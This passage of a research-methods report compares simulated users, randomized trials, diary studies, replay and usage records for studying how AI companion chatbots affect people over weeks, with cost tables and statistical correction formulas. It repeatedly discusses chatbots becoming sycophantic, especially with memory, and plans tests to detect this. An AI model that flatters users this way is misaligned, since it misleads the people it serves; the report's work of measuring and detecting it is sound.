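A good match within single sessions can't replace that evidence, because small errors in what carries over can add up. Imagine that each conversation with a companion adds 0.1 to a user's attachment, and that only a share r of the existing attachment lasts until the next conversation:

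attachment after a session = r × attachment after the previous session + 0.1

If r is 0.7 for people and 0.9 for simulated users, both groups would be at 0.1 after the first session, so a one-session test would show no difference between them. After 12 sessions, people would be at 0.33 and simulated users at 0.72.

Researchers could test this by adding a simulated twin of each participant to a randomized trial. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, for example, they could have based each twin's persona on the participant's baseline survey. The twin would have had 12 conversations with the same version of the chatbot as the participant and answered the same questions. The researchers would then have subtracted the effect of sycophancy in people from its effect in the twins, as Huang did for pushback.

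Such a trial would need many people. Simulated twins are cheap enough to run repeatedly, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the human participants. By the 16 / d² rule, a trial as large as the one on sycophancy could detect a mismatch of about 0.22 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effects that trial found in people. It could just about detect a simulator that did not react to sycophancy, but it would usually miss one that reacted half as strongly as people. Detecting a mismatch of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people per group.

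Simulated users can also be tested on how their reactions change from session to session. People's sense that the chatbot understood them rose in the sycophancy trial but fell in the trial of warm and cold models. Reproducing both trends, given only the starting surveys and the two chatbots, would be harder than matching a single average. The model playing the users would have to predate the published results, or it might reproduce them from its training data.

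## What each design costs and how the designs can be combined

Each additional week costs a dollar or two per simulated user and $25 or more in pay per real participant. But both kinds of study also need months of staff time, so simulation is much cheaper overall mainly at large scale. The cheaper designs are most useful for deciding which questions to study with an expensive one.

### The price of one user-week

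A user-week is one week of use by one person, real or simulated. The estimates below assume that a model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and that a researcher costs $15,000 a month.

| Design | Arithmetic | Cost per user-week |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | $100 for 28 daily sessions over four weeks | $25 |
| Diary study | $35 for four days, scaled up to seven | $61 |
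| Simulated user | 133 model calls, each reading 3,000 tokens and writing 300 | $1.80 |
| Business simulation | 4.33 million tokens read and 1.54 million written | $36 |
| Usage records | $123,600 spread over 78,000 user-weeks | $1.58 |

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab received $100 for completing it. They chatted with ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, according to Fang and colleagues, so they were paid about $40 per hour of conversation. Most of that payment was for regular attendance and completed surveys.

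The diary figure comes from the four-day study of people who use several AI models, where participants earned about $2.70 per entry. Participants in the two-week diary study on emotional support earned less per week (£15 to £20) but more per entry (about £8 to £10). Staff time costs far more than either payment. If interviewing one participant and reading their entries takes ten hours, that adds about $940 per person.

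The simulated user follows the design of Shen and colleagues, in which a full day takes 14 model calls for the conversation and at least five for other tasks, such as updating the user's state and grading. The table uses 19 calls a day and an assumed number of tokens per call.

A business simulation has no user, so its cost figure is for one simulated week of an agent's work. For this estimate, an agent is assumed to write 80 million tokens across 4,500 messages in a year of Vending-Bench 2, and to read 50,000 tokens of context before each message. A one-year run then costs about $1,875, and the 130 runs per agent in the invented example of compounding luck would cost about $244,000.

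Phang and colleagues describe collecting data from usage records as free for the company that owns the platform, but analyzing the data costs money. The estimate includes $90,000 for two researchers over three months, $30,000 for secure access and privacy review, and $3,600 for 36 million automatic labels from a small, cheap model. These costs cover 6,000 people over 13 weeks. Outsiders can also get data cheaply. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for each donated ChatGPT history, and the histories covered an average of 102 weeks, so each week of use cost about five cents.

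Only the last row of the table includes staff costs. Adding the same $90,000 to the trial, which had 981 participants over four weeks, raises its cost to $48 per user-week. Adding it to the study by Shen and colleagues, which simulated 12,960 days, raises its cost to about $50 per user-week. Collecting more data is cheaper with simulation, because doubling the simulation would add about $3,300, compared with $98,100 for the trial.

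Replay produces single replies instead of user-weeks. At the same prices, each reply costs about 1.4 cents before grading.

### Results about a model that has gone

Spending more money on a trial cannot shorten it much. A trial with six weeks of use takes 13 weeks, including three to recruit participants and four to analyze the results. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released four reasoning models for ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. If a trial began on the day a model was released, users would usually no longer have that model by the time the results were ready. A simulated month can finish overnight, and a replay can finish within days.

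The delay matters most when researchers want to know how one particular model behaves. A trial that compares two versions of a feature, such as memory switched on and off, may remain useful after the model changes. Researchers can check by giving a sample of the trial's conversations to the new model with each version of the feature. If its replies differ in the same way, the finding probably still applies, although users may react differently to other qualities of the new model. An open-weight model, like the one in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, avoids part of the problem because no provider can withdraw it.

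### Records, a survey and a trial on the same subject

Phang and colleagues combined three designs to study affective use, meaning conversations in which people express or seek emotion. They analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and ran the trial described earlier.

For the platform records, the researchers followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature. Users joined this group the first day they were among the 1,000 most active and stayed in it for the rest of the study. Randomly chosen voice users were the comparison group. Only a language model read the conversations. It first checked whether each one touched on any of five themes, such as loneliness or dependence, and if so, looked for more specific signs, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name.

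These records could show how affective use is distributed in ordinary life. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given sign of it in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half. An average over all users would have hidden this small group. But the records lacked basic facts such as users' gender, and they could not show whether any change in a person came from the chatbot or from something else in their life.

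The survey added information about how people saw ChatGPT. The researchers could link answers to conversation labels for around 400 users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. This suggests the labels capture something real. But the survey is weak evidence about users in general because people chose whether to answer, and it appeared only on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

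The trial could test whether voice or conversation topic caused a difference. It also had survey answers from before and after, which the records lacked. But only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it, and most had to follow assigned topics.

Heavy ChatGPT users showed more emotional signs in both the platform records and the trial. But trial participants also chose how much to use ChatGPT, so self-selection may have biased both correlations.

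The platform data and the trial gave different results on voice. On the platform, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the text version of the chatbot showed more emotional signs in its own messages than either voice version did. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which is the most likely explanation. The platform records alone would have suggested that the voice feature itself caused the difference. Still, the trial did not exactly reproduce the ordinary product, because its voice versions had special instructions about their personality and nearly 70% of participants had never used voice before.

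The researchers also measured change over time by fitting a straight line to each heavy user's daily share of conversations with a given sign. Most lines were flat or fell, and a small number rose. Part of the fall may come from how users joined the group. If someone's busiest days are also their most emotional ones, a line that starts on a very busy day will tend to fall even if the person hasn't changed. Starting the line a few weeks after each user joined would reduce this problem.

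The study could have linked its three parts more closely. Participants in the trial used accounts created for the study, so the platform records cannot show how they used ChatGPT before or after the trial. With consent, researchers could follow participants' ordinary accounts for six months after a trial, at very little cost per user-week.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

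Real and simulated users can also be part of the same estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for correcting a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements. Applied to simulated users, it has three steps. Researchers simulate every human participant, measure the average error of these simulated twins, and subtract it from the result of a much larger simulation:

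corrected average = average of all simulated users − average error of the twins

Suppose 10,000 simulated users average 3.2 on a five-point scale of dependence on a chatbot. A study of 200 real people finds an average of 2.6, while simulated twins of the same people average 3.1. The twins' average is 0.5 too high, so subtracting 0.5 from 3.2 gives a corrected average of 2.7.

The correction removes bias, however large, if the people are a random sample of the population that the simulated users represent and the model has not learned from their answers. But the estimated error is itself uncertain, and with a poor simulator it can add more noise than the simulation removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, w:

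corrected average = people's average + w × (average of all simulated users − average of the twins)

A weight of 1 gives the 2.7 above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With a very large number of simulated users, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the n people:

variance = Var(person's score − w × twin's score) / n

The best weight is r × (standard deviation of people's scores / standard deviation of twins' scores), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This weight reduces the variance to (1 − r²) times what it would be with the same people and no simulation. For the same precision, a study needs 25% fewer participants if r is 0.5 and 64% fewer if r is 0.8.

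Simulated people have so far fallen well short of that. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied the method to experiments with simulated participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions alone. By the formula, adjusted for the limited number of simulations, this corresponds to an r of about 0.35.

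In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had four models play the role of real respondents and answer survey questions about diet, the economy and politics. Without correction, the four methods of simulation missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. With 100 human answers and the best weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement must come from the human answers, because the average of 100 randomly chosen people is unbiased without any simulation. The simulation added precision, and the largest gain was equivalent to surveying 14% more people, which again implies an r of about 0.35.

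With the weight fixed at 1, every method made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone. This is because, by the formula, a weight of 1 multiplies the variance by 2 × (1 − r) if simulated scores vary as much as real ones, so the variance falls only if r is above 0.5. The models in this study were small or old, and newer ones may do better. But Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently on two occasions, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

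### When simulated twins pay for themselves

The (1 − r²) rule treats simulations as free. If a person costs h and a simulated participant costs c, the cheapest mix of the two that matches the precision of a human-only study costs this fraction of its price:

(√(1 − r²) + r × √(c / h))²

The table compares a single survey answer with a four-week trial. The survey prices of $5 per person and $0.01 per simulated answer are illustrative figures from *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026). The trial prices are $100 per person and $1.80 per simulated user for the full four weeks.

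| Correlation r | Cost of the mixed survey | Cost of the mixed four-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 91% | 106% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 66% |

At the correlation seen so far between simulated twins and real participants, twins save a little money in a survey but not in a month-long trial, where simulating a month of life costs too much, relative to a participant's pay, for the little information it adds. Cheaper models would lower the correlation needed for twins to save money. In the package's example, the simulated answers cut the variance almost in half for the same budget, but van Loon and Kanopka generated that data with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77.

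In a trial, researchers also need to correct each group separately, because a simulator may overreact to one version of the AI but not to another. The package lets them choose a different weight for each group.

The correlation may be lower still for change over time. A twin based on a participant's first survey inherits that person's starting score, which makes its final score look accurate. Suppose starting scores have a variance of 4 and changes during the study have a variance of 1, for people and twins alike. Even if a twin's change is unrelated to the person's change, their final scores correlate at 4 / 5 = 0.8. By the formula, using the twin would seem to cut the required sample by 64%. But adjusting for the starting score, which researchers already have, would cut it by 80%, and adding the twin would then reduce it no further.

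Change is also harder to predict because it depends on events that the first survey could not include, such as a breakup in week three. Subtracting one answer from another also combines the random error in both. Simulated users' weak reactions to daily circumstances, described in the previous section, would lower r further. Researchers should therefore run a small pilot to measure r for change, after adjusting for the starting score, before paying for thousands of simulated months.

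*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) suggests asking more people the questions on which simulated answers are hardest to correct. In two surveys, a model's forecasts of this difficulty correlated with the actual difficulty at 0.73 and 0.48. A study over weeks could sensibly apply this idea by using simulations to help measure stable opinions and most of the human sample for questions about change.

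### A sequence for one question

Phang and colleagues say that if they repeated their trial, they would vary personalization features such as memory. The short study of 38 students suggests that a stored profile can make a model more agreeable, but it doesn't show whether the effect grows. A provider that wants to know whether an assistant with memory becomes more sycophantic over months could begin with the cheap designs and continue only if the results justify it.

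| Step | Result that would stop or redirect the work |
|---|---|
| Simulation to find cases | The test misses an assistant deliberately made more sycophantic each week: repair the simulation, or go straight to replay |
| Replay to estimate rates | Memory makes almost no difference, however old it is: skip the trial and monitor after release. One week of memory has the same effect as 25: test a short exposure instead of a long one |
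| Trial to find causes | Replies become more sycophantic but users do not change: correct the model and shorten the follow-up. Users change but replies do not: look for another cause, such as closeness |
| Records after release | The rate of sycophantic replies exceeds the range the trial supports: switch memory off for some users and take the new cases back to simulation |

For the simulation, researchers could run 200 simulated users for ten weeks, once with memory and once without, for a total of 4,000 user-weeks at a cost of about $7,200. Basing the users on real people's chat histories can make them more varied. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 1,584 personas, made by combining at least six months of chats from each of 22 people with two levels of health literacy, six general tones and six tones for talking about health. Reviewers judged the simulated statements faithful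 to the person about as often as the person's own statements (87.9% and 88.0%). Because the personas come from only 22 people, they vary more in how they speak than in their circumstances.

This step should produce a list of situations to examine, such as an assistant that stores a user's guess about a colleague as a fact, but not an estimate of how common they are. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A significant result from simulated users can therefore provide almost no evidence of a real effect.

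Researchers could then use replay to measure how often the listed situations arise and see what the assistant does in them. The provider could take 50,000 recent conversations from people who have used memory for at least 25 weeks and agreed to such research. The new model would answer each one with and without the stored memory, which would cost about $2,700 including grading. For a smaller sample, researchers could roll each person's memory back to what it contained after 1, 10 and 25 weeks. Recorded users cannot react to the new replies, so a large effect would still need to be tested in a trial.

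Before recruiting anyone, the team could test the trial's surveys on simulated participants, which can help find confusing questions even if their average answers are wrong. *UnexpectedParrots* is a tool that looks for misunderstandings in simulated participants' reasoning. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports that the tool's criticisms often matched problems that researchers otherwise found only in pilots or interviews with people, even when it was doubtful that the simulated answers were realistic.

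The trial would randomly assign participants to an assistant with or without memory. To detect an effect of d = 0.2, 400 people in each group would need to finish. Paying them $25 a week for six weeks would cost $120,000, about 12 times as much as the first two steps together. Each week, researchers would copy every participant's assistant, ask the copy a fixed set of questions, and discard it. The answers would show whether the assistant has changed, separately from any change in what participants talk about. Surveys would show whether the participants have changed too.

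The trial should also include ordinary conversations on topics that participants choose. If it tested only situations from the simulation, it would miss any problem that simulated users never produce.

After release, the provider could give memory to a random half of willing users first and follow both halves for six months, tracking how many leave. This would cover a longer period than the trial, with users who aren't paid to stay. If the two halves differ only after week ten, the six-week trial was too short, and the next one should recruit people who already have months of stored memory and switch it off for half of them.
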